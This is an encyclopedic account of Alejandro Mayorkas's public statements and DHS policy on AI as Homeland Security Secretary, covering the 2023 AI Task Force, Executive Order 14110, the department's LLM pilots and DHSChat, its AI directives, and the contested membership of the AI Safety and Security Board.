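# Alejandro Mayorkas's public statements on AI safety and security as Secretary of Homeland Security

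## The April 2023 speech and the department's first AI task force

Alejandro Mayorkas is an American lawyer who served as Secretary of Homeland Security under President Joe Biden from 2 February 2021 to 20 January 2025. He began his government career as a federal prosecutor in Los Angeles. Under President Obama, he ran the agency that handles visas and citizenship, then spent three years as the department's deputy secretary. His work in that role included cybersecurity.

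Congress created the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) after the attacks of 11 September 2001 by merging 22 agencies. It has about 260,000 staff and covers borders, immigration, disaster response and cybersecurity. It also helps to protect critical infrastructure, the government's term for 16 sectors, such as energy, water, transport and finance, whose failure would endanger security, the economy or public health. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a DHS agency, does much of the work of protecting these sectors.

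DHS already used some AI before 2023, but the subject became urgent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Reuters' *US Homeland security chief creating artificial intelligence task force*, the chatbot's sudden popularity had officials around the world rushing to work out how to use the technology and how to prevent its misuse. DHS faced both problems, since customs officers could use the new tools, but so could smugglers and hostile governments. Power companies and banks might also build AI into systems that the country depends on.

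Mayorkas's views on AI safety and security appear in speeches, press calls, interviews and prepared statements. The Record's *Mayorkas*, for example, covers a keynote and a reporters' roundtable at a security conference in May 2024, while Axios' *Mayorkas* (2023) and Axios (2024) contain shorter remarks. A search found no signed op-eds. Much of the evidence is therefore spoken, some of it unscripted, and journalists often chose the quotations. The April 2023 speech is an exception because a full transcript exists.

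### The address at the Council on Foreign Relations

Mayorkas spoke on 21 April 2023 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, which published the transcript as *Tackling an Evolving Threat Landscape* (2023). He opened by saying that he had asked a generative AI model, which produces text or images on request, to describe in one sentence how threats to the homeland had changed over twenty years. The answer, generated within seconds, was that the focus had widened from counterterrorism to a mix that included cyberattacks, domestic extremism and COVID-19. Mayorkas called this a "straightforward answer to an important question".

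He used this warm-up device to set out an attitude that he kept for the rest of his term. He was fascinated by what AI might discover, worried about its "capacity for error" and its effect on people, and alert to the harm an adversary could do with it. He added that AI was entering everyday life in an "uncharted and basically unmanaged fashion", but he did not go on to propose rules for the companies building the models.

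Most of the speech covered other subjects, including fentanyl, child exploitation, extreme weather, migration and China. Mayorkas returned to AI near the end, when he announced two new initiatives, one on AI and the other a 90-day review of threats from China. He promised that DHS would lead in the responsible use of AI and in defending against its malicious use. The department's own AI would be "rigorously tested to avoid bias and disparate impact" and "clearly explainable to the people we serve". Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than another.

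This promise covered AI that DHS itself runs, so a traveller whom an algorithm flags for inspection might be able to invoke it. It did not cover AI that private companies sell to everyone else. Mayorkas gave no test, threshold or date that anyone could use to check whether the department had kept the promise.

He had also asked the Homeland Security Advisory Council, a panel of outside advisers, to study how DHS should use AI and defend against it. He argued that the pace of change required action that day, before the council had reported its findings, so he announced the department's first Artificial Intelligence Task Force.

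### What the Task Force was for

In the speech Mayorkas named two areas of work, trade and fentanyl. In trade, AI would help officers screen cargo, spot imports made with forced labour and manage supply chain risk. Against fentanyl, he wanted AI to detect shipments, trace the chemicals that go into the drug and identify key points in criminal networks. Earlier in the speech he had cited a rise in overdose deaths from 46,802 in 2018 to 71,238 in 2021.

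MeriTalk, a government technology news site, listed two more jobs for the Task Force that Mayorkas had left out of the speech: applying AI to digital forensics in child sexual abuse cases, and assessing how AI would affect critical infrastructure. The Task Force had 60 days to submit a roadmap with milestones.

Reporters described the task force differently. MeriTalk introduced it as a group that would examine the "negative repercussions" of AI's spread. CyberScoop's *Homeland Security chief Mayorkas announces 90-day China sprint and AI task force* described a group that would work out how to build AI into the department's work, and Washington Examiner's *Mayorkas deploys artificial intelligence to assist with border security* (2023) put the border in its headline. CyberScoop's description fits the task force's four jobs best, because three of them are ways for DHS to use AI. The fourth,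 the infrastructure assessment, concerns risks from AI that other people deploy, and it was one of the two jobs Mayorkas did not mention in his speech.

His answers after the speech suggest the same thing. Margaret Brennan, the CBS journalist who chaired the session, reminded him that he had told Congress a month earlier that AI could be a "force multiplier" for Border Patrol agents, and asked whether he had any measure of success yet. Mayorkas admitted that DHS was at a "nascent stage". He said the department's science chief, Dimitri Kusnezov, and its chief information officer, Eric Hysen, would lead the Task Force. When Brennan suggested that the aim was to relieve agents of mundane tasks, he objected to the word "mundane", preferring "daily critical work". He added that the Task Force should "widen that aperture" beyond such tasks and consult outside experts on how wide it should be.

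### "Leave the metaphysics to somebody else"

A few minutes later, an audience member, Alan Raul of the law firm Sidley Austin, pointed out that Mayorkas had promised explainable AI while some technologists admitted that they did not know how their own systems worked. Raul cited an article by Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and a letter in which Elon Musk and others had warned of AI's "peril to civilization". He asked whether the department and its Task Force would look at "these metaphysical issues, along with the mundane", and whether this was a homeland security issue at all.

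Mayorkas replied that the latest *Economist* covered AI at length and that he had not yet opened it. He said that, given the department's to-do list, he would "leave the metaphysics to somebody else", and added, "I think we're going to be operational."

Three sentences of banter are weak evidence of what Mayorkas thought, and it was Raul who introduced the word "metaphysical," which invited the answer he got. But neither of the things Raul had asked about was metaphysical, and by accepting the word Mayorkas dismissed both. Whether anyone can explain a model's output is an engineering problem, and Mayorkas had promised explainability that same morning. Whether AI could endanger civilisation depends on what future systems will be able to do and who will control them, which is hard to determine, but people can gather evidence on it.

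On this account, the department's remit covered what people and organizations do with AI, including smugglers, foreign hackers, customs officers, and utilities that install new software. It excluded the inner workings of the models and the chance that they might cause a catastrophe nobody intended.

There is a decent case for this narrow scope, since the Task Force had two months to produce a plan and both of its leaders had other jobs. Asking it to address AI's effect on the future of civilisation as well would probably have yielded a vague chapter and delayed the cargo scanners. Other parts of government were also better placed to consider such questions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, already had a general framework for managing AI risks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024), a think tank, later argued that debates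 about large-scale AI risks tend to be confused and fragmented, which makes it hard for policymakers to decide what to tackle first. Mayorkas had encountered this confusion himself. In February 2024, Axios reported his remark that one person would tell him AI was "going to cure cancer on Wednesday" and the next would take a very different view.

Congress had already made Mayorkas jointly responsible, with the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, for assessing global catastrophic risk. It did so in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed in December 2022 and now part of the U.S. Code. The act defined existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" and gave the Secretary one year to deliver expert estimates of such risks over the next 30 years. It did not name AI, but it listed accidental or intentional threats from "the use and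 development of emerging technologies" alongside nuclear war and asteroids.

When Raul asked whether a threat to civilisation was a homeland security issue, it had already been one under the law for four months. Mayorkas could have told him that a different office was handling it.

The department did get there eventually. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation RAND, wrote the assessment, and by the account of Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, DHS published it around the end of October 2024, some ten months after the deadline for reporting to Congress. AI was one of the six risks it covered. (Pielke writes that Congress had asked for AI specifically, but the wording of the statute is only "emerging technologies".)

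On balance, the division of labour is a fair defence of the Task Force but a weaker one of Mayorkas. A small working group can reasonably stick to cargo and fentanyl, but the Secretary had a broader duty. In the speech, he had urged his audience to avoid the "failures of imagination" that the 9/11 Commission blamed for the attacks, and to "imagine the otherwise unimaginable". His examples were deadlier opioids, mass displacement after a natural disaster, 3-D printed weapons and hackers holding a city's services to ransom; he did not include an AI system that its makers could not control. A search for published reactions to the exchange found none, so it seems to have caused little concern at the time.

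### Congress responds

The first response from Congress came the same day. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Statement on DHS Establishment of AI Task Force* (2023), Zoe Lofgren of California called the announcement "a positive step forward" in reducing AI's risks while using it for security.

Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired the House Oversight subcommittee on cybersecurity and information technology. In a letter of 15 May 2023, published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), she applauded the Task Force's goal but made two complaints.

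The first was about the border. Mace had read the memorandum of 20 April in which Mayorkas directed Kusnezov to set up the Task Force. It listed four tasks and did not use the terms "illegal immigration", "irregular migration", "border patrol agents" or "border security". She contrasted this with the more than 2.76 million illegal crossings of the south-western border in fiscal year 2022, and urged Mayorkas to direct the Task Force to work on the border too. She was right about the wording, though her complaint seems at odds with the Washington Examiner's headline. Screening cargo and catching fentanyl are border work by any ordinary standard, but they deal with goods, and Mace was asking about people crossing the border.

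Mace also complained that the Biden administration had no single approach to AI. The White House had issued a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and was preparing an executive order to keep American technology investment out of China, a Commerce Department agency was planning a report on AI policy, and DHS now had its own task force. Mace wanted one policy that would complement NIST's framework, and she asked how DHS would fit its work in with these other efforts.

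She requested a staff briefing by 25 May, which DHS could give privately without publishing anything. Neither Mace nor Lofgren took up Raul's question. The subcommittee was pressing Mayorkas to be more operational in one more area.

### What Executive Order 14110 added

Biden supplied something closer to a single policy on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110, a set of instructions on AI to almost the whole federal government. It stood until 20 January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). These were the main jobs for DHS:

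| Task for the Secretary of Homeland Security | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Receive other agencies' assessments of AI risks in each infrastructure sector | 90 days, then yearly |
| Work NIST's risk framework into safety guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators | 180 days |
| Set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure | None given |
| Run a pilot that uses AI to find and fix flaws in government software outside national security systems | 180 days |
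| Evaluate how AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and report to the President | 180 days |
| Develop a way to stress-test the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material | 180 days after a related White House framework |
| Review immigration routes for AI experts | 180 days |
| Develop a programme against AI-related theft of intellectual property | 180 days |
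| Plan how to encourage other countries to adopt the infrastructure guidelines | 270 days |

Most of this is the operational work that Mayorkas had said he wanted, on a far larger scale than the Task Force. Two items go beyond that. Within 240 days of the infrastructure guidelines' completion, White House officials were to coordinate steps by agencies to make them, or suitable parts of them, mandatory. The weapons report had to include recommendations on regulating or overseeing how developers train, release and use the models concerned. This meant DHS had to consider what the most capable models can do, a question Mayorkas had seemed happy to avoid in April.

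Mayorkas welcomed the assignment, saying in a prepared statement that the President had asked DHS to play "a critical role in ensuring that AI is used safely and securely". Hendrix (2023), in *White House Executive Order on AI Gives Sweeping Mandate to DHS*, thought the department had perhaps the longest to-do list of any agency and doubted that it had earned such a mandate. He pointed to a Brennan Center report that found a lack of transparency in the department's automated immigration systems, and to news reports that a DHS facial recognition app failed for Black users. Mayorkas had pledged in April to prevent failures of this kind. Hendrix suggested that DHS might have to improve its own record before it could reliably lead others.

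Biden opened the order by saying that AI "holds extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". Mayorkas and Raul had both paired benefit and danger in much the same way on the morning of the speech six months earlier, though only Raul used the word "peril". The pairing was common in 2023, and there is no sign that the speech influenced the order. Biden added fraud, disinformation, lost jobs and weaker competition to the dangers Mayorkas had named, which were error, bias and hostile use.

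The biggest difference is in the order's definitions. Biden created a category of powerful general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of his three examples was a model that permits "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception, which is close to what Raul had been asking about. Biden assigned monitoring this risk mainly to the Secretary of Commerce, who was to require developers of such models to report their training plans, security measures and the results of safety tests, including tests for whether a model could copy itself.

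## AI as a tool for the department's own work

Executive Order 14110 gave DHS the job of helping to protect the country from AI used by others, and Mayorkas argued that the department also had to use the technology itself. At an Axios event in Washington in November 2023, a month after Biden signed the order, he said DHS meant "to lead in the use of AI" and linked this to "the defense against the adversarial use of AI", according to Defense One's *DHS aims to lead in fight against ‘adversarial’ AI*. Explaining the department's hurry to the *New York Times* in March 2024, he said that "one cannot ignore" AI and that anyone who was not "forward-leaning" about its potential for good and for harm would act too late. These remarks also appear in PYMNTS's *Department of Homeland Security First Gov’t Agency to Embrace AI*.

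Mayorkas's remarks fit together into roughly the following argument, though he does not seem to have set it out in steps. Smugglers and hackers will adopt AI whatever DHS does. Officials who have never worked with it will misjudge what it can do for an attacker, and they should learn this before an attack rather than during one. The department should therefore start using AI now on its own cargo lanes and case files, where it may be useful anyway. The argument is weakest in assuming that this experience carries over to defence, because an official could spend a year summarising reports with a chatbot and learn little about how a hacker would use one.

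### The truck and the missing children

Mayorkas gave his best-known example at the same Axios event. He said DHS was using AI to spot vehicles with unusual travel patterns at the border, and that "in 1.4 seconds, we identified an anomaly" in a truck that turned out to hold about 75 kilograms of narcotics. GovCIO Media's *DHS Sees AI as Key for Fighting Drug, Border Crimes* reported the remark.

Finding the drugs was a real result, but it involved only one truck. The 1.4 seconds measures the software's speed. Judging its accuracy would also require knowing how many trucks without drugs it flagged and how many with drugs it missed, and GovCIO Media's account gives neither number.

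His other example was finding missing children. Software could use an old photograph to show how an abducted child might look years later, and Mayorkas said DHS had "actually recovered children" this way, though he did not say how many. In August 2023, Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the department's investigative arm, finished an operation in which agents used a related technique, enhancing old images with AI, and identified more than 300 previously unknown victims of abuse. That figure covers the whole operation, so it does not show how many victims the agents would have found without AI.

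The children's cases also illustrate the other half of his argument, because people were using AI to make child sexual abuse material. PYMNTS listed stopping them as one of the jobs for the AI experts DHS planned to hire. The same investigators would have to use image models and recognise images made by them.

### The AI Corps

Mayorkas looked for those experts at a recruiting event in Mountain View, California, in February 2024. He wanted to hire at least 50 that year for a new "AI Corps", modelled on the U.S. Digital Service, a team of technologists inside the White House. Axios' *Homeland Security seeks AI talent from Silicon Valley* quoted him on his "underlying impatience" to prove that government could do everything the private sector can. He also told the crowd that "trust is earned", especially on privacy and civil liberties. Eric Hysen, the chief information officer, recalled seeing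 more paper in his first few weeks in government than in his entire previous career.

DHS had received more than 2,000 applications to the AI Corps by March 2024 and more than 3,000 by April. Axios' *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members* (2024) named the first ten recruits in June, including the former head of a YouTube team on election misinformation and a former technology chief of the U.S. Naval Observatory. DHS had 31 members by the end of October and still planned to reach 50 by the end of the year. In December, Mayorkas said it had 39, with "six or eight" more on the way. The department had therefore filled just over three-quarters of the 50 posts about a month before he left.

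### Three pilots for $5 million

The department released its AI roadmap in March 2024. In its opening letter, Mayorkas and Hysen called it the "most detailed AI plan" that any federal agency had yet produced, according to Washington Technology's *DHS unveils new AI roadmap* (2024). The main practical step was three trials of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They would cost about $5 million in all, according to FEDagent's *DHS Announces AI Roadmap, Pilot Projects*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were the partners for the models, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon provided cloud computing. Chief executives of several of these companies joined Mayorkas's safety board the following month. DHS also promised that privacy and civil rights experts would work with each team.

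In the first pilot, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) had trainee officers practise interviews on a chatbot that played an asylum seeker. Mayorkas said in GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Roadmap Outlines Trustworthy Development Plan* that the machine had learned to imitate an applicant's reluctance to talk about private or traumatic experiences. Michael Boyce, who ran the AI Corps, wanted the chatbot to "hallucinate" (produce false statements) because real interviews go through interpreters and are full of confusion and gaps. This was a clever choice of task, because hallucination, a well-known defect of chatbots, did no harm there and might have helped.

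DHS had hoped that AI training would help officers remember the law, make more accurate decisions and need less retraining. According to Washington Technology's *DHS highlights hiring and project milestones on anniversary of Biden’s AI order* (2024), DHS reported in October 2024 that officers liked the tool and found it easy to use, but this feedback does not show whether they made better decisions.

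The second pilot tested Mayorkas's November 2023 claim that AI could find connections across thousands of interview reports "in a matter of seconds". HSI used an open-source model, which anyone may download and modify, to summarise and search investigative reports. DHS concluded that the tools were "valuable" and that open-source models gave investigators the flexibility to experiment. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* quotes these findings, which include no figures for the time saved or for mistakes in the summaries.

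The third pilot, at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), used a model to draft plans that help towns prepare for floods, fires and other hazards. The hope was that more communities could then apply for federal grants. FEMA learned that users needed to understand AI better and that community feedback was "an important first step". FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order* reasonably judged that the agency was still at a preliminary stage.

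David Larrimore, a senior technology official at DHS, admitted at an industry event in November 2024 that the hardest part was recognising that the department's own data "was garbage", MeriTalk reported, and that his colleagues had to work hard to make it usable. He agreed with an IBM executive that the USCIS pilot had been the most successful. That month, Mayorkas told reporters that the pilots had "demonstrated tremendous AI capabilities" and that DHS was already building the successes into its operations.

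"Tremendous" is hard to reconcile with those findings. Pilots exist to uncover such problems, and finding bad data may well be worth $5 million. But DHS had set measurable goals, such as accuracy and retention, and then reported impressions instead of measurements.

The pilots also gave little support to the claim that using AI teaches an agency to defend against it. In January 2025 DHS published a playbook for other government bodies, and Nextgov's *DHS launches new AI playbook for public sector* (2025) lists its seven lessons. They cover matters such as support from senior leaders, technical infrastructure, hiring and user feedback. They include advice on managing safety risks in an agency's own tools, but none is about adversaries. The closest thing to evidence for the claim came from separate work under the executive order, in which DHS and the Defense Department used AI to deal with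 software vulnerabilities.

### DHSChat and the limits he stated

DHS launched its own chatbot, DHSChat, in December 2024. *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (Boyce, 2024) announced that it was open to roughly 19,000 headquarters staff and to selected users in ten of the department's agencies. Employees had been allowed to use commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Claude since 2023, but only with public information. DHSChat ran on a secure internal system, so staff could have it summarise non-public documents or write code.

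Axios' *Mayorkas unveils new chatbot for Homeland Security staff* lists data that remained off limits, including classified material, Social Security numbers, medical records and personal information about refugees and asylum seekers. "I wouldn't want to communicate hubris," Mayorkas said of the product. "I think that humility is required." He expected to find flaws and fix them along the way.

The one productivity figure from this period also calls for some caution. HSToday's *DHS Launches DHSChat* reported that AI had made work on grant communications 25 to 50 per cent more efficient, while Hansen, a MeriTalk reporter, gave the gain as "up to 25 percent". Neither explained how the gain was measured. According to HSToday, it came from commercial tools that staff had used earlier, so it was not a result of DHSChat.

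Mayorkas had stated firmer limits at another Axios event in March 2024. He said every part of DHS could use AI, provided the department learned to use it responsibly. But he also said AI "will not replace the DHS employee" and that some work needed a person. An officer who interviews a refugee has to decide whether the refugee is telling the truth, and Mayorkas said he would be "reticent to turn that over to a machine". DHS kept to that limit in the USCIS pilot, which it used for training and not to decide anyone's eligibility.

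Mayorkas hoped that his AI projects would survive the change of administration, and at least one, DHSChat, did. In *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*, Murray (2025) told Coast Guard staff in June 2025 that a new DHS policy barred them from using commercial chatbots for work, and that DHSChat was now open to all of them. The data they could use with it had also expanded to include personally identifiable information and sensitive law enforcement material. Murray did not mention Social Security numbers or medical records, so the strictest of the 2024 limits may still have applied.

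### "As invested in the safeguards"

In the December interview, Axios asked Mayorkas whether the incoming Trump administration would care as much about bias and civil liberties. He said he was "confident that they will be as invested in the safeguards as are we", because generative AI could not succeed without them, and added, "I hope they appreciate that."

The department had been adding to the safeguards he meant since 2023. That August he issued a policy statement that put his April pledge on bias testing into writing, and in September DHS (2023) announced the policy and Hysen's appointment as its first chief AI officer. On 15 January 2025, five days before Mayorkas left, the department replaced the statement with a longer set of rules, Directive 139-08. According to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*, the directive barred staff from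 relying on AI alone to take enforcement action against someone or to deny government benefits. It also barred them from using AI to profile people improperly by race, religion, disability and similar traits, or for "unlawful or improper" mass surveillance.

The Trump administration revised the directive, and the new version took effect in September 2026. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) found it mostly in line with the old one. The table compares their main points, and its purchasing details come from *DHS Releases Directive on AI Use & Acquisition* (Edwards, 2025).

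| Subject | January 2025 | Since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Improper large-scale surveillance | Banned | Banned, with minimal changes |
| Chief privacy officer's duty | Ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections | Ensure that AI "complies" with them |
| Equity and underserved communities | Language promoting equity | Removed or edited |
| Environment | Technical terms in AI contracts should assess sustainability | Language on sustainability removed or edited |
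| Sharing | No comparable instruction reported | DHS must share its AI code, models and data across government and publish code as open source |
| Waivers | No general power reported | The chief AI officer may waive any requirement, including the bans |

Wilkinson's critics focused on the last row. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He objected that the officer could lift a ban without independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiry date. A waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy", but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, thought any competent official could write a justification that met that condition.

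The condition has some effect, since no waiver can make illegal surveillance legal. The officer can waive only what the directive adds to existing law, such as the ban on surveillance that is lawful but "improper". Mayorkas's department contributed those additions. Wilkinson did not report any use of the waiver power.

In September 2026 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that carries out deportations, awarded a $125 million contract to Thomson Reuters Special Services. The company's services would allow ICE to monitor a million people and try to identify crime and fraud before they happen. ICE said that its use of AI was subject to governance and reporting requirements, and that it would check any AI in the contract against Directive 139-08. That commitment does not answer the objection that the chief AI officer can waive the directive. DHS had been working on the surveillance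 system with another contractor, CACI, since at least 2020, before Mayorkas took office, so the project is not purely a Trump-era one.

The department's rules have survived better than the staff who checked compliance with them. The Trump administration cut the department's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties. JURIST's *Trump administration confirms Department of Homeland Security oversight office cuts* quotes spokesperson Tricia McLaughlin, who defended the cuts by saying that such offices had "obstructed immigration enforcement" and often acted as "internal adversaries". Mayorkas's prediction assumed that safeguards help AI succeed, whereas McLaughlin described the department's own safeguard offices as obstacles. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website directive on face recognition and face capture technologies* reports that a 2023 directive limiting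 face recognition disappeared from the DHS website after 14 February 2025, although the policy may still be in force.

Mayorkas was right that most of the written safeguards would survive but wrong to expect equal investment in them, given the cuts to the civil rights office and the new waiver.

### The AI inventory

Outsiders can check some of this in the department's AI inventory, a public list of the systems it uses. Under Mayorkas it grew from 67 entries in 2023 to 158 active uses in December 2024, which Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* called a significant achievement. But his record on openness was mixed. The 2024 report "Automating Deportation" found DHS breaking existing rules on transparency and oversight, its researchers recalled in Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security’s AI Inventory*.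 They said pressure from civil rights groups led the department to end some AI programmes and review its inventory.

Two years later, the dispute is over how DHS classifies its AI tools. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's own minimal standards. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) explains one way this happens. White House policy requires agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. DHS has kept several immigration tools out of that category on the grounds that a person reviews the output before anyone acts. One is a border surveillance tower that detects people and alerts agents.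 DHS says the AI "merely alerts", but Froude, an analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, argues that the alert determines where armed agents go.

Froude has the stronger argument about the tower, because agents cannot watch the whole border themselves and will mostly go where it sends them. Her reasoning also applies to the truck in Mayorkas's example, which the software picked out before anyone found the narcotics. Mayorkas had offered human judgement as a safeguard, and DHS now cites it as a reason to skip other safeguards.

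## Why AI company chiefs were given seats on the safety board

DHS could try out AI in its own offices, but it does not run the country's airlines, pipelines or banks, and in most sectors it cannot tell the owners what software to install. Mayorkas therefore had to rely largely on advice. On 26 April 2024 he announced the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required him to set up. Its 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. Critics soon objected that these companies had a financial interest in the advice they would give.

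### What the Board could do

DHS gave the Board two initial jobs in the announcement, which appears in full in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024). The Board would write recommendations on using AI safely in essential services, for organizations such as pipeline operators, power grid operators and internet providers. It would also be a forum where DHS, infrastructure companies and AI developers could share information about security risks. The members would meet in early May and then every quarter.

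The Board's recommendations were not binding. The Department of Homeland Security's founding notice, *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), limited members to giving the Secretary information and advice. Mayorkas chaired the Board without a vote, appointed its members and could dismiss them at will. Their terms were two years, but the Board did not last that long.

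Mayorkas also exempted the Board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, citing the "sensitive nature of the subject matter". That law normally requires panels of outside advisers to announce their meetings, open them to the public and release their papers. He appointed the members as representatives, who speak for an interest, rather than as "special government employees", who must obey federal conflict-of-interest rules. Both choices matter for judging what the critics said, though neither got much attention at the time.

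### Mayorkas's reasons

Mayorkas explained his choices on a press call on the day of the launch, in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, and at the RSA Conference, a cybersecurity event in San Francisco, on 7 May. He told the *Journal* that failing to deploy AI safely in critical infrastructure "can be devastating", a remark also quoted in *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang, and more join the federal AI safety board* (Morris, 2024). On the call, he said AI could greatly improve the services that infrastructure provides, but that its "errant use" could be "tremendously debilitating".

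Mayorkas told reporters it was "very important to bring key developers" to the Board, according to Shepardson (2024), in *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board*. He also mentioned their experience and their power to shape how AI develops, according to ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*. Their power may be the better reason, because DHS could have hired experienced engineers, as it was already trying to do for its AI Corps, but an engineer at DHS cannot change what OpenAI releases.

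Mayorkas also insisted that the Board would focus on practical solutions, not theory, the same preference he had shown a year earlier when he left the "metaphysics" to somebody else. On this view, an airline chief who has to keep planes flying helps guard against advice that sounds good but cannot work. He had helped to pick the members, and he praised the governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle as "already ahead of the curve" on AI, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech CEOs Altman, Nadella, Pichai and Others Join Government AI Safety Board*. When reporters raised criticisms of OpenAI's Sam Altman, Mayorkas said he had had "no hesitation" about choosing him.

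The argument that the board needed people with practical experience would have been more convincing if more of its members had run infrastructure. Companies that build AI had far more seats than the operators who would have to deal with its effects. Outside the technology industry, only three members ran infrastructure companies: Delta Air Lines, the oil producer Occidental Petroleum and the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. Mayorkas named finance and food among the sectors he had in mind, but no bank, food company or hospital had a seat. Power and water had some representation through the mayor of Seattle, because the city owns its utilities.

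### The fake Biden calls

A reporter on the press call asked about robocalls made that January, shortly before the New Hampshire primary, in which an AI-generated imitation of Biden's voice urged people not to vote. According to The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder*, Mayorkas said the incident was the reason the Board was needed. He had also been talking to experts about "shallow fakes", which are real videos or pictures with small changes that alter their message.

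The calls are an odd fit for this Board. Elections were within its remit, because DHS has treated election systems as critical infrastructure since 2017, but the caller deceived voters over the telephone and did not tamper with voting machines. Stopping such calls is mostly a job for phone carriers, the makers of voice-cloning software and the police, and none of the big carriers had a seat. Adobe, which makes image-editing software, was probably the member best placed to help with altered pictures.

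Mayorkas also said this in answer to a question, not as part of his prepared case, so it may be unfair to rely on it heavily. The announcement was mainly about cyberattacks on infrastructure like pipelines and railways, a danger that fits the board's membership much better. DHS had warned in its threat assessment for 2024 that AI could make such attacks larger, faster and harder to detect.

### Counting the members

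SecurityWeek reported that corporate executives "dominate" the Board. At the RSA Conference, Mayorkas answered such complaints by pointing to the academics and civil rights leaders on it, and SC Media reported that he said civilians made up nearly half of the members. DHS published all 22 names.

| Group | Members | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and chip companies | Altman (OpenAI), Amodei (Anthropic), Huang (Nvidia), Krishna (IBM), Nadella (Microsoft), Narayen (Adobe), Pichai (Alphabet), Selipsky (Amazon Web Services), Su (AMD) | 9 | 41% |
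| Other companies | Bastian (Delta), Hollub (Occidental), Robbins (Cisco), Warden (Northrop Grumman) | 4 | 18% |
| Public officials | Harrell (mayor of Seattle), Moore (governor of Maryland), Prabhakar (White House science office) | 3 | 14% |
| Civil society and academia | Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Givens (Center for Democracy & Technology), Hewitt (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), Li (Stanford), Turner Lee (Brookings), Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) | 6 | 27% |

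"Civilians" is a strange word here, since nobody on the list was a serving soldier. If it means academics and campaigners, the people Mayorkas had just mentioned, the figure is 6 out of 22, or 27 per cent, well below half. The most generous sensible reading also counts the three public officials (a governor, a mayor and the President's science adviser), which makes 9, or 41 per cent. The word may be SC Media's and not his, because the article paraphrases him here.

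Company executives held 13 of the 22 seats, or 59 per cent, so SecurityWeek's word "dominate" is fair. They could have won a simple majority vote, which would have taken 12 votes, without anyone else. The nine executives from AI and chip companies would have needed three more votes. Counting Cisco, a borderline case because it makes network equipment, would raise the nine to ten.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing group Humane Intelligence, said on stage with Mayorkas that the Board was "more than just heavy hitters in tech". At least 12 of its members came from outside the technology industry.

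The founding notice allowed up to 35 members, so Mayorkas had 13 seats left. He could have filled them all with campaigners and academics, which would have made the executives a minority of 13 out of 35. The empty seats also weaken any excuse for leaving somebody out.

### "Foxes guarding the hen house"

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who once helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, criticized the appointments on X, writing that "Foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement." *Big Tech is pouring hundreds of billions into AI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes her post alongside Mayorkas's answer to the *Wall Street Journal* that the executives "understand the mission of this board" and that it was "not a mission that is about business development".

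This answer misses Gebru's point, which was about incentives. An executive can understand a mission and, without being dishonest, still prefer the version of it that sells more software. If a power company asks whether it should let an AI system manage its grid, a board full of AI vendors will probably spend more time on how to do it safely than on whether to do it at all.

DHS was also a customer of some companies on the Board. Five of the nine AI and chip companies represented, including OpenAI and Microsoft, were already working on the department's AI pilots. The pilots were small and do not prove favouritism, but these ties make the phrase "business development" awkward.

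Mayorkas could have defended the appointments better by pointing out that the Board could not approve a model, block one or excuse a company from any rule. Goldman made a related point in his favour, that a board on deploying AI in infrastructure obviously needs to hear from the companies that will deploy it.

Even so, advice from such a group can be influential. Biden had already told officials to consider making parts of DHS's separate safety guidelines for infrastructure mandatory, so companies had a reason to care what the department came to consider good practice. Goldman also gave some reason to doubt that companies would cooperate voluntarily. She cited a *Politico* report that neither OpenAI nor Meta had let Britain's AI Safety Institute test models before release, although Altman had agreed the year before to share OpenAI's models with the British government.

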